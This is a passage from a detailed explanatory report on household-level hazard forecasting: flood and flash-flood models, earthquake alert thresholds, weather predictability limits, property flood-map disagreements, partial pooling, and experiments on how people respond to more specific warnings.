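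Many of the records are inexact. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 60% had the right place and time, and 82% were close enough to be useful, for example with the right district or within a day of the flood's peak. If the sample was representative, around 470,000 records are not usable. A conference abstract, *Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), gives about 800,000 events and a precision of 75%, probably because the team counted or filtered the reports differently. It also notes that news coverage favours recent events and populated places. If no journalist reports a flooded street, it is missing from the archive, and a model trained on the archive will treat it as dry.

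Groundsource also contains dates and places, but no repair bills or depths inside houses. So it can help predict where a flood will happen, but it can't provide the vulnerability function for number 12.

### Google's forecasts for rivers and cities

Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead and urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, according to *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026). The river forecasts cover more than two billion people in 150 countries. The neural network used for these forecasts estimates river flow at a given point from recent weather, the weather forecast and fixed features of the land that drains to that point.

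In *RiverFormer*, Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) compared their network's forecasts with the published forecasts of Google's 2024 river model at 1,033 gauges. They scored both with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is like the Brier skill score but for amounts of water, and used the river's average flow as the reference forecast. At the median gauge, Google's model scored 0.56 and RiverFormer 0.59, a difference small enough to be chance. So at a typical gauge, both models remove a bit more than half of the squared error from guessing the average. This is useful but doesn't show much about the worst floods, because the test contained only 92 days of flooding at a level that a river reaches about once in 20 years. Most of the gauges (738) were also in North America.

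Both models output a flow at a gauge, and the calculation for numbers 12 and 14 starts from that flow. Neither includes buildings or residents, so neither accounts for vulnerability.

Flash floods are harder to predict because they can happen far from any gauge. Google trained a separate network on Groundsource to forecast them, as Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) explain in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*. For each square of 20 by 20 kilometres, the model estimates whether a flash flood is likely in the next 24 hours. Besides the weather, its inputs include the terrain, how well the soil absorbs water and how built-up the area is. It covers places with more than 100 people per square kilometre, so even at that minimum density, a square contains 40,000 people, all with the same forecast.

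Zlydenko and Cohen say the squares are large mainly because the weather data available worldwide is coarse. The archive is much more detailed than this forecast, and some of its records name a street. The model has no data on the strength of buildings or the health of residents, so it can reflect vulnerability only indirectly. Journalists mostly report floods that affect people, so the model may learn where floods get reported as well as where water collects.

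As a benchmark, Zlydenko and Cohen scored the National Weather Service's flash flood warnings on the same 20-kilometre squares. The warnings had a probability of detection of 0.22 and a false alarm ratio of 0.56. They report that Google's model does about as well in many of the countries that flood most often, including some in South America and South-East Asia. That would help countries with few radars or hydrologists. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the American forecasters, who design their warnings for smaller areas and shorter periods. It also overstates false alarms for both systems, because some floods never reach the news. When the Google team checked 100 alerts per continent by hand, many apparent false alarms turned out to be real floods.

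### Maps of neighbourhood flooding

The US National Water Center, part of the federal weather and ocean agency, maps floods at a much finer scale. Its maps show which land is likely to be under water, using a measure called Height Above Nearest Drainage. For every spot on a terrain map, software calculates the height above the bed of the stream it drains into. If the stream is forecast to be 4 metres deep, the map marks every spot less than 4 metres above the bed as flooded, and a spot at 3 metres is shown under 1 metre of water. This method is much quicker than solving equations for moving water, so it can cover a whole country.

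The river levels come from two sources. Regional forecast centres predict the flow along about 110,000 miles of river. For another 3.4 million miles, the maps rely on the National Water Model, a computer simulation of the country's rivers and streams. The National Weather Service describes that part as completely automated, so a family beside a small creek is more likely to get a map that no forecaster has checked.

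The maps covered 10% of the US population in 2023, when the National Weather Service labelled them experimental, and 60% by September 2025, according to PreventionWeb. The agency planned to cover everyone in 2026.

The maps seem to have helped in July 2026, when more than 20 inches of rain fell on part of southern Texas. *From Mapping to Prediction* (Graham and Speranza, 2026) reports that the forecast predicted half of the town of D'Hanis would be under water by dark, and that sheriffs went door to door to get people out. Graham and Speranza were writing for Esri, which sells mapping software, and one evacuation can't show how often the maps are right. They also say that residents took the danger seriously because they remembered the Kerrville flood, which had killed more than 130 people a year earlier.

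These maps come closest to completing the second step for the whole country, but they contain no floor heights, building types or occupants, so numbers 12 and 14 would look the same on them. A local authority could add the missing steps if it had surveyed its houses. The sheriffs in D'Hanis didn't need those steps, because it makes sense to knock on every door when half a town is about to flood.

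### A wind model for tribal communities

Some models are presented as usable for individual households, although their data cannot support that use. *Interpretable Dual-Stream Learning for Local Wind Hazard Prediction in Vulnerable Communities* (Nishu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for Native American communities in the Midwest, meant to assess the risk to individual blocks or households. The model classifies wind events as low or high risk, and it was right for 98.6% of 2,000 test cases.

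All the weather data come from one airport station in Sioux City, Iowa. The model combines six measurements, such as wind speed and humidity, with a short written description of each event. It has no information about any house or the people who live there, so every household near the airport would get the same prediction. Vulnerability is reflected only in the reports of damage.

Those reports are the bigger problem, because they can include damage that is known only after the storm. One description reads "Extreme gusts caused significant property damage", and the model has to classify the event as high-risk or not, which depends partly on whether it damaged property. The test therefore mostly measures how well the model recognises descriptions of damage.

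The simpler models' scores support this. Since 1,467 of the 2,000 test cases were low-risk, always answering "low" would be right 73.4% of the time. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, got 73.0% from the weather measurements alone. A decision tree got 80%. The best supposedly numerical model reached 98.0%, but according to Nishu and colleagues' description of their method, it used words from the written reports. When they removed wind speed or gust strength from the full model, its confidence didn't change, which would be very odd for a real forecast of wind damage. A fair test would use only information available before each storm and would include places away from the airport.

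### Thresholds set on site

A community can skip much of the calculation with a simple form of site-specific early warning, based on the point at which harm begins there. Suppose the residents of a street remember that the only road out flooded three times, each time when the gauge at the bridge read 3.6 metres. If the river usually takes two hours to rise from 3.0 to 3.6 metres, they can agree to leave at 3.0. The threshold reflects the street's drains, walls and dips without anyone having to model them, because they all affected the floods that people remember.

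Residents can also find floods that official models miss. Lawrence (2026) reports in *FEMA said these Savannah neighborhoods were not flooding. Residents knew otherwise* that federal models missed chronic flooding in some neighbourhoods of Savannah, Georgia, and that the city asked residents for data. The city wanted the data for fixing its drains, but the same observations could also help set a warning threshold.

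More elaborate systems use sensors. Zlydenko and Cohen list Barcelona, Manila and Barranquilla in Colombia among the places with their own flash flood systems, which measure rain, water levels and flow speed. They consider these systems highly accurate but hard to extend to other places, because each place needs its own equipment and engineers to calibrate it. A threshold from memory costs almost nothing, but it may fail in a flood bigger than any that people remember, or after a developer has paved the fields upstream. It also applies to the whole street, so the resident with the oxygen machine might need to leave earlier, at 2.5 metres.

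### Heat indoors and on the body

Heat warnings come closest to household level, partly because a cheap thermometer can measure the hazard in a particular room. The steps are the same as for a flood. A weather service forecasts the outdoor temperature, a building model converts it to an indoor temperature, and the household gets advice if that temperature passes a threshold set for its occupants. A top-floor flat with large west-facing windows can stay dangerously hot at night while a shaded flat downstairs is comfortable.

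*A Systematic Review of Heat Health Warning Systems* (N and Lee, 2025) examined 46 publications from before August 2022 and found only two on warnings for individual households that account for the building. One, by Gustin and colleagues, proposed a warning system for homes with thresholds for indoor temperature and an index of cumulative heat. The other estimated the lowest, average and highest room temperatures in a generic residential building.

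Germany was the only country in the review whose working system included indoor temperature. Its weather service simulates east- and west-facing rooms in a standard modern building at night. This should be a better guide to the danger at home than outdoor temperature alone, but everyone in an area gets the result for the same imaginary building, even people in old attic flats, which will be hotter.

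The right threshold also depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. In Seoul, the first alert level was 33°C, but one study in the review found significantly more heat illness and hospital admissions between 30°C and 33°C. N and Lee argue that people at particular risk usually need an alert at a lower temperature than the general public. By that reasoning, a household's threshold should be set for its most vulnerable member.

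Six more studies dealt with personalised warnings. Four of them covered three projects, ClimApp, Heat-Shield and Worklimate, which combine weather forecasts with phone apps, location data or wearable devices. ClimApp tailors its advice to the user's profile, including for people who look after children or older relatives. The other two projects concentrate on workers, who may be in most danger when they are away from home. Such systems can account for clothing, physical activity, age and illness, so they include vulnerability directly, unlike Google's flood forecasts.

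A fifth study tested a prototype that monitors skin temperature, heart rate, blood oxygen and sweating to detect heat stress. This avoids having to predict how a particular body will respond, but it gives up most of the lead time. A reading taken when somebody is already overheating can prompt her to stop work, but it can't help her arrange to spend the next night somewhere cooler. N and Lee recommend combining the device with a forecast, which would make more sense than replacing the forecast.

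N and Lee conclude that there isn't enough evidence on whether household and personalised warnings reduce deaths or illness. Among the eight studies, automated phone warnings in Longueuil, near Montreal, showed the clearest benefit. Vulnerable people who received them adapted better to the heat and used health services less. This is encouraging for phone warnings, but the system didn't need to model each home or put a sensor on each person, so its success isn't evidence that doing so would help.

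## How fine can a forecast be before its own errors outweigh the gain?

In the example of numbers 12 and 14, the possible water levels outside were given. In reality, somebody has to predict these levels, and a prediction for one address contains errors that largely cancel out over a region. If these errors are bigger than the differences between neighbours, a household is better off with the regional figure. For earthquakes, such errors can be large.

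### Shaking at a single address

Earthquake early warning detects earthquakes that have already started rather than predicting them. Seismometers near the source pick up the first waves, software estimates the magnitude and location, and an alert goes out seconds before the strong shaking arrives. To decide whom to alert, most systems use a formula fitted to past earthquakes that gives the median shaking for a given magnitude and distance. Japan alerts a whole subprefecture if the expected shaking anywhere in it passes a set level.

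Actual shaking varies widely around the median. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, put one standard deviation at about a factor of two, even when the magnitude and location are known exactly. About two-thirds of sites therefore get between half and twice the predicted shaking. If P is the predicted shaking and D is the level at which damage begins, then

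chance of damage = Φ(log₂(P/D))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If P equals D, the chance is 50%. If P is half of D, the prediction is one standard deviation short, and the chance is about 16%. At a quarter of D, it is about 2%.

Minson and colleagues simulated 10 million earthquakes scattered across California to test a hypothetical warning system that is given each earthquake's final size and extent the moment it begins. The simulated user suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20% of gravity, which is very strong shaking, and the system sent an alert whenever it predicted shaking above that level. Excluding earthquakes that rightly produced no alert, 63% of the outcomes were missed alerts, 25% were correct alerts and the rest were false alerts.

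Missed alerts are so common because small earthquakes are common. With each one-unit drop in magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times as frequent, but the shaking only halves. Of 10 earthquakes with predicted shaking exactly at the damage threshold, about five will cause damage. Of 100 smaller earthquakes at the same distance, with half the predicted shaking, about 16 will cause damage, and the system sends no alert for any of them.

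The remedy is to alert people when damage is possible but unlikely:

| Alert if the chance of damage is at least | Predicted shaking that triggers the alert | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6%*g* | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 20%*g* | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.2%*g* | 73% | 70% |

Whether so many false alerts are acceptable depends on the cost-loss ratio. Getting under a desk takes a few seconds and may prevent a serious injury. For a user whose loss is 100 times the cost of acting, Minson and colleagues calculate that alerts at a 50% chance of damage cut total costs by 28%, while alerts at a 5% chance cut them by 80%, even though 79% of those alerts are false. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so the operator may gain little from such a system.

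Low thresholds also give people more time. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) explains that strong shaking requires an earthquake that is very close or has grown very large. A system that waits until it can predict strong shaking therefore loses seconds that people need. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through a real alert algorithm. With thresholds set at weak or light shaking, some areas that later shook strongly or severely would have had up to 20 to 30 seconds' warning. Unlike the imaginary perfect system, the algorithm initially put one of the earthquakes in the wrong place.

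Minson and colleagues estimate that measurements from the earthquake in progress could reduce the variability by about 20%. The chance of damage when the prediction is half the threshold would then fall from 16% to about 11%. Even then, neighbours whose predicted shaking differs by a tenth would face almost the same risk, so separate shaking forecasts for them would add little. Knowing that one of the houses is unreinforced brick would be much more useful.

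### Why small-scale weather is harder to predict

Weather forecasts lose their detail with time, starting with the smallest features. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double roughly every three days. Errors in the individual clouds within it double faster, and errors in the eddies within the clouds double faster still. These small-scale errors then spread to larger scales.

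Finer models therefore bring diminishing returns. Palmer takes a model that can predict low-pressure systems seven days ahead from perfect observations. Its errors come from everything smaller than its grid squares. Halving the width of the squares removes some of that error, but the remaining errors are at a smaller scale and grow twice as fast, so the forecast range increases by only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the total range never exceeds 14 days, however fine the grid.

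Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, tested how small errors grow in a model of the whole atmosphere on a 4-kilometre grid. Judt ran the model twice, the second time with the starting temperatures changed by random amounts of about a hundredth of a degree. For the first two days the differences between the runs grew mainly through thunderstorms and other small-scale weather, and then they spread to whole weather systems. Judt puts the overall limit of prediction at two to three weeks. Knowing the starting state almost perfectly at every scale, instead of only at the scale of large weather systems, would add at most two days. Earlier regional studies that Judt cites found that features the size of thunderstorm clusters can become unpredictable within hours.

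A forecaster might know two days ahead that violent storms will cross a region, but not know which valley will get the worst rain until an hour or two before it falls.

Small-scale winds near the ground may be an exception. Judt found that some of them stayed predictable for longer than theory suggests, perhaps because hills keep steering the air in the same way, but wasn't sure that this predictability is useful. The ground and the buildings on it are much clearer exceptions. The floor heights of numbers 12 and 14 are as certain a week before a flood as an hour before it. Details about a house and its occupants can therefore improve a forecast even when it is too early to predict the rain in equally fine detail.

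### A storm in the wrong valley

If a detailed model puts a storm slightly out of place, the usual scores count the error twice, once for missing the storm where it happened and once for the false alarm where it was forecast. Forecasters call this the double penalty. Haiden and Lledó (2023) point out in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* that such a forecast gets twice the error of one with no storm at all, although most people would find the forecast with the misplaced storm more useful.

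Suppose a storm will drench one of ten valleys. A detailed model predicts the right valley 30% of the time, and when it is wrong, the storm is equally likely to hit any of the other nine. The table shows the expected squared error summed over all ten valleys.

| Forecast | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| 100% for the model's valley, 0% for the others | 1.40 |
| 0% everywhere | 1.00 |
| 10% everywhere | 0.90 |
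| 30% for the model's valley, 7.8% for each of the others | 0.86 |

The detailed model's forecast contains some information, since the valley it picks has three times the average risk. But presenting that pick as a certainty scores worse than forecasting no storm, while converting it into probabilities that match the actual risk gives the best score in the table.

Neighbourhood scores measure how much detail in a forecast is usable. The most common is the Fractions Skill Score (FSS). An analyst chooses a threshold, such as 20 millimetres of rain in a day, and draws a box around each point on the map. In each box, f is the fraction of the area where the forecast exceeds the threshold, and o is the fraction where the actual rain did. Then

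FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / Σ(f² + o²)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and analysts recalculate it with larger boxes to see how it improves. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2023) gives a simple formula for a narrow band of rain. The score is 1 − d/w, where d is the distance between the forecast band and the real one and w is the width of the box. If the forecast is 10 kilometres out, the score is 0 for boxes up to 10 kilometres wide, 0.5 for 20-kilometre boxes and 0.9 for 100-kilometre boxes. Such a forecast is useful to a county placing its rescue crews, but it is not precise enough to distinguish between neighbouring streets.

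Haiden and Lledó treat a score of 0.5 as a rough minimum for a useful forecast. They scored daily rain forecasts for Europe from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In December 2019, forecasts of at least 1 millimetre were useful at almost every scale up to ten days ahead. In June, when more rain falls in showers, they stopped being useful after eight or nine days, even in boxes 100 to 200 kilometres wide. Forecasts of 20 millimetres or more, which matter most for flash floods, had some skill in winter at short lead times and large scales, but little in summer.

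The cut-off of 0.5 is only a convention. Antonio and Aitchison show that its usual derivation is inconsistent, and note that forecasts that score below 0.5 can have considerable skill. They suggest comparing a forecast with a random forecast that predicts rain just as often.

Scoring also affects which forecasts modellers produce. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) shows that a score based on squared error is best when the forecast varies less than the real weather. If the correlation between the two is 0.6, the best-scoring forecast has 60% of the real variation. Modellers who tune a system to such a score will smooth away the peaks, including the extreme rain that people most need to know about. Neighbourhood scores reduce this incentive but don't remove it.

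### Maps that disagree about which houses flood

Models used for long-term flood maps can give similar results for a region but different results for individual houses, even though these maps should be better suited to fine detail than forecasts of particular storms. The maps estimate how likely each property is to flood in any year, so they don't have to predict where a storm will go.

In *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024) compared a national flood model with their own local model in Los Angeles County. The national model comes from First Street, a company that estimates climate risks for individual properties. The model's maps show 3-metre squares, but it calculates river and street flooding on a 30-metre grid and then fills in the detail from the terrain. The researchers ran their local model with and without the county's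 153,280 street drain inlets.

In First Street's data, 495,000 people were at risk from a flood with a 1% chance each year. The local model gave 425,000 without street drains and about a third fewer with them. For individual municipalities, its estimates typically differed from First Street's by a factor of about four without the drains and seven with them.

The researchers then divided the area that both models showed as flooded by the area that at least one of them did. The score was 24% without street drains and 20% with them. Schubert and colleagues describe this as roughly a one-in-four chance that the models agree on which properties are at risk, but the measure is stricter than that suggests, since two models that each mark 100 houses and have 40 in common score only 25%. First Street's flooded area was also 2.57 times as large as that of the local model with drains, so the score for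 that comparison could not have exceeded 39%. These figures imply that First Street marked about 60% of the land that flooded in the local model, but that only 23% of the land it marked flooded in that model.

This is still poor agreement for anyone deciding whether to buy flood barriers. The comparison doesn't show which model is right, because the researchers tuned the drains to the county's design standards, not to measurements from a real flood. The local model includes drainage that the national one has to approximate, which is a good reason to prefer it in a city. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, reports that the California governor's office and the utility Southern California Edison have adopted the researchers' method.

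Other comparisons also found that models disagree about individual properties. Bloomberg Green compared a private flood model with an open-source academic one in Los Angeles County and found similar scores for only about one property in five (Insurance Journal, 2024). Dusseau and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison of two other companies, XDI and Jupiter Intelligence, whose flood and wildfire data were similar for whole states but differed systematically for individual properties. Few such comparisons exist, because the companies publish little of their data.

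These disagreements became a commercial problem in 2025. Zillow, the largest US property listings site, began showing First Street's scores for flood, wildfire, wind, heat and air quality in September 2024, but removed them from more than a million listings in November 2025. *Zillow Quietly Removes Climate Risk Scores From Listings* (Garza, 2025) reports that Zillow now links to First Street's website instead. SEJ's *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* reports that estate agents had complained that the scores hurt sales, and that homeowners had found no way to challenge them.

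Zillow removed the climate risk scores after pressure from CRMLS, a Californian service that supplies listings to property sites. Its head, Art Carter, told RISMedia (2025) that some homes had a very high projected chance of flooding "despite having no flood activity for decades". CRMLS also asked Realtor.com, Redfin and Homes.com to remove the probabilities and flood maps from its listings, and some sites changed their displays, according to Inman (2025). First Street's spokesman, Matthew Eby, replied that the risk remains even if the scores are removed, according to Engadget's *Zillow removes climate risk scores after agents complain about sales*.

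Carter's argument is weak for a single house. A home with a 5% chance of flooding each year has a 21% chance of staying dry for 30 years. At 1% a year, the chance is 74%. The argument would be much stronger if most of the homes rated at 5%, in many places, had stayed dry for that long. First Street's estimates also account for future climate change, so past floods are an imperfect test of them.

Carter had no objection to First Street's general flood scores, because they don't state a probability. That seems like a reason to object to them, because without a stated probability, households can't compare the risk with the cost of acting and researchers can't check the scores against later floods. If the probabilities are unreliable for single houses, it would be better to publish them with a margin of error.

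### Combining the street with the region

Forecasters can give a margin of error to warn people not to rely too much on a fine forecast. They can also make the estimate itself more accurate through partial pooling, which pulls a small group's figure towards the average for a larger group. The less data the small group has, the stronger the pull.

Suppose that 10% of the houses in a region flood in a typical severe storm. The true rate varies from street to street, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. For a street where n houses have been through one such storm, the pooled estimate is

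w × (the street's rate) + (1 − w) × (the region's rate), with w = n/(n + 24)

The 24 comes from dividing the average variance within streets (0.09 − 0.06² = 0.0864) by the variance between them (0.06² = 0.0036). If three of the six houses on a street flooded, the raw rate is 50%. The weight w is 6/30, or 0.2, so the pooled estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. If 48 of 96 houses flooded, the raw rate is still 50%, but w is 0.8 and the pooled estimate is 42%. If none of six houses flooded, the raw rate is zero and the pooled estimate is 8%.

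The same assumptions show how small a group can be before its own figure does more harm than good. These are the typical errors, in percentage points:

| Houses on the street | Street's own rate | Regional rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 96 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

For streets with fewer than 24 houses, the regional average is a better guide than the street's own record. The pooled estimate is more accurate than either at every street size, so a forecaster who pools doesn't have to choose one level of detail. But for six houses, pooling only reduces the error from the regional rate's 6.0 points to 5.4, which may not justify the cost of collecting the data.

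The break-even point of 24 depends on the invented numbers and would be lower if streets differed more. The example also assumes that houses flood independently, but one blocked culvert can flood a whole street. Ninety-six houses in one storm may then provide little more evidence than a handful, so forecasters would need records from several storms.

Pooling can also hide a street that really is exceptional. If the six houses stand beside a bad culvert and face a 50% risk, residents given an estimate of 18% could skip a precaution that is worth taking above 20%. It helps to give a range with the estimate. If the true rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates, there is a 95% chance that this street's rate lies between about 7% and 33%. That range is wide enough to justify sending somebody to look at the culvert. Forecasters who know about the culvert can pool the street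 with others that have bad culverts, instead of with the whole region.

First Street's river model already borrows data in a similar way. Schubert and colleagues explain that it groups river gauges by climate and type of catchment to estimate extreme flows where measurements are scarce. When the method's developers tested it worldwide, the average error was about 80%, so borrowed data can't fully replace local measurements. The error is probably smaller around Los Angeles, where there are many gauges.

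### What AI weather models have improved

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving physical equations. They now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of accuracy up to two weeks ahead, with a tiny fraction of the computation, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026).

For extreme heat, the evidence has moved in favour of AI models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) compared probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The AI models missed far fewer heat records and were well calibrated for extremes. Earlier in 2026, a study by Zhang and colleagues had found physics-based models better at record heat, cold and wind. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*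 (2026) points out that such studies differ in their data, choice of models, definitions of an extreme and scores. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a score designed to treat both kinds of model fairly and found no significant disadvantage for AI.

AI forecasts are now probably the better choice for record heat. The study of heat records does not show whether AI models can predict rain or tropical cyclones more extreme than any in the historical record, because such events are too rare for a firm test.

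AI models also poorly reproduce how quickly uncertainty grows at small scales at the start of a forecast. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found this fault in all four ensemble models it examined, including Google DeepMind's GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS. An ensemble with this fault could understate the uncertainty in local detail in the first hours.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the same fault helps to explain why AI models are so accurate at large scales. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so a model learns their average effect on large weather systems without their errors. The researchers tested this on Pangu-Weather, an AI model with separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, which was trained on faster changes, small errors grew much more like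 those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only two days.

The fault may matter little for large-scale forecasts, because today's observations are already too sparse to capture small-scale weather at the start of a forecast. Some researchers also doubt that small errors limit large-scale prediction as much as Palmer's argument implies. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Google DeepMind's GraphCast model gave useful forecasts up to 27.5 days ahead after the researchers optimised its starting conditions. This optimisation works only in hindsight, so forecasters cannot use it today, but the result suggests that forecasts this long may be possible.

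So far, the gains for households are mainly in the regional part of the forecast. Most global AI models learn from data produced by a physics-based model with a grid of about 31 kilometres, so one grid square can contain both the riverside and the hill. This is less of a problem for heat, because a heatwave covers a wide area and a building model or an indoor thermometer can supply the local detail. It is more of a problem for a cloudburst, because the local detail needed is where the rain will fall.

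*The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an AI model that forecasts how rivers respond to rain. It predicts river flow hour by hour, estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and can use new gauge readings without being retrained. Its developers trained it on records from 516 US river basins from 1990 to 2003 and tested it on records from 2009 to 2014. It generally outperformed the best earlier hourly AI models, including at high flows, but was less accurate in the middle of the country than near the coasts. Hourly forecasts matter for flash floods because a river can rise and fall so quickly that its daily average doesn't show the flood.

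## Do people respond differently to more specific advice?

Many experiments have tested whether more specific messages lead more people to protect themselves, but "more specific" can mean different things. The forecast may distinguish between more places or levels of probability. The message may describe the likely damage as well as the weather. Or the message may name the reader's suburb without adding any information about the risk. Evidence that a change of wording works doesn't show that a finer forecast would work too.

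### A suburb's name in the subject line

In December 2023, ahead of the Australian bushfire season, a large bank emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in fire-prone parts of New South Wales. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) describes the experiment. Each customer was randomly assigned one of two versions of the email. Both versions recommended clearing leaves from the gutters, keeping the lawn well maintained and removing anything that burns easily. A button at the end led to a web page with more information.

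In the emails sent to 6,461 customers, the subject line and header named the customer's suburb. The other 6,524 customers received an email with a generic subject line and header. The body of both emails named the suburb and said that the property there might be in a bushfire-prone area. The first group therefore learned nothing more about its risk than the second, and only saw the suburb's name earlier and more often.

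| | Generic heading | Suburb in heading |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | 3,473 (53.2%) | 3,548 (54.9%) |
| Clicked the button | 31 (0.48%) | 62 (0.96%) |
| Visited the web page | 4 (0.06%) | 19 (0.29%) |

Naming the suburb in emails roughly doubled the odds of clicking (plausible range 1.33 to 3.16 times), which meant one extra click for about every 207 emails. Adding the name is still worthwhile because it costs almost nothing.

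The results for opening the email were inconclusive, partly because some mail servers record every message as opened. It is therefore hard to tell whether the name persuaded more people to open the email or made those who opened it more interested. Nobel and Hiscox think the name made the danger feel closer and appealed to people's attachment to their suburb. It may also just have made a bank's email look less like advertising.

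Before the trial, the researchers registered page visits as their main outcome. They later switched to clicks because the bank's system missed some visits, such as those by customers who weren't logged in. The switch is less suspicious than such a change normally would be, because page visits show an even larger effect, though that effect is based on only 23 visits.

A bigger limitation is that nobody measured whether people prepared their homes, so the trial can't show whether naming the suburb made any house safer. Clicks are a poor substitute because a customer could read the web page and do nothing, or follow the three steps in the email without clicking. If one in 20 customers in the generic group cleared their gutters after reading the email, that would be 326 customers, about ten times the number who clicked.

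### Rating the flood as well as the wind

Forecasters usually rate hurricanes from 1 to 5 on the Saffir-Simpson scale, which measures only wind. But storm surge causes 49% of hurricane deaths in the United States, rain 27% and wind 8%, according to research cited in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025). Mol and colleagues tested the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which rates wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5 and then combines them. The overall category is at least as high as that of the worst hazard. It is one higher if two hazards share a category of 3 or above, and it can reach 6.

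The 4,000 participants lived in US states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Each read warnings about ten imaginary hurricanes heading for an imaginary home town, and the warnings used either the old scale or the new one. Both groups received the same forecasts of wind speed, surge height and rainfall. "Hurricane Psi" would bring 31 inches of rain. It was a category 3 storm on the old scale and a category 5 on the new one, which also gave separate ratings of 3 for wind, 1 for surge and 5 for rain. The new scale did not make the forecast more specific, but readers who saw it did not have to work out for themselves how bad 31 inches of rain is.

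People who saw the new scale correctly identified the main hazard for 3.7 of the ten storms on average, compared with 1.3 for those who saw the old one. Even 3.7 is not impressive, since anyone who always answered "wind" would have scored 2. Scores were low partly because the researchers accepted only one answer even when two hazards were equally severe. More lenient scoring doubled the average across both groups from 2.5 to 5, and people who saw the new scale still scored higher.

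The new scale changed people's intention to evacuate in both directions. They rated it from 1 (very likely to stay) to 5 (very likely to go):

| | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Four storms rated at least two categories higher on the new scale | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Two storms with the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Mol and colleagues had expected the increase but not the decrease, which was about twice as large. They suggest that an eight-foot surge sounds less alarming once it is labeled category 2. The decrease could be an improvement if the people who changed their minds did not need to leave. But one of the two storms was a category 3, the level at which some coastal residents say they start to evacuate.

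Overall, the gap in intentions between the two kinds of storm grew from 1.0 to 1.6 points. The change in this gap is a good way to judge more specific advice, which is meant to get people at high risk to act and to spare people at low risk the trouble. Such advice could be working well even if the total number who act stays the same. Reporting only the average response would hide this.

The results for precautions at home were weaker. Slightly more people chose sandbags with the new scale, but the difference did not meet the strict standard the researchers had set in advance. The choice of window protection didn't change, as they had predicted, because both scales rate wind the same way.

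### Describing the damage

Impact-based warnings also describe the effects the weather will have. In most experiments on them, participants imagine a situation and say how they would react. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) reviews several. In one, participants played a factory operator deciding whether to order workers to shelter from a tornado. In another, they imagined receiving a thunderstorm warning on a hike in the Swiss mountains. In both, describing the impacts made people more likely to say that they would act. But a third study found no effect on intentions, and a fourth found that beyond a certain point, describing worse damage made no further difference.

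Weyrich and colleagues then ran an experiment with real storms. From December 2018 to February 2019, they randomly assigned users of the Swiss weather app Wetter-Alarm to receive wind warnings with or without a description of likely impacts. Both versions gave the same advice, such as securing loose objects and avoiding forests. Each warning linked to a survey, and the analysis covers 2,615 people who answered it.

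Of these, 1,426 said that the warning affected their safety or their daily routine. About 61% of them had already adapted or cancelled their activities, 30% planned to, and 9% did not intend to change anything. The description of impacts made no detectable difference to what people did or planned to do (p = 0.963). It also didn't make the warnings more credible or easier to understand, and it made people only slightly more concerned.

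A high p-value doesn't prove that the effect was zero, but with more than 1,400 people a large effect would probably have been visible. The experiment is good evidence that in ordinary gales, a few words about damage add little to a warning that already contains advice. The result may not hold for longer descriptions, extreme storms or warnings without advice. App users who answer a survey about the weather may also pay more attention to any warning than other people do.

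The researchers attribute the null result to fear. They argue that in a real storm the basic warning frightens people enough to make them act, whereas someone imagining a storm has time to weigh the details. As evidence, they cite the finding that people responded more strongly when the wind was closer. But their response scale gives 4 points to someone who has already adapted an activity and only 3 to someone who firmly plans to cancel one. People who answered the survey long before the wind arrived often had no reason to act yet, so they would tend to score lower whether or not they were afraid. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of message, because the messages were assigned at random.

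The hurricane experiment also used an imagined storm, so its participants were in no danger and did not have to pack. Weyrich and colleagues warn that such studies may predict real behaviour poorly. Their own trial comes closer to real behaviour but still relies on participants' own reports.

### Stating the odds

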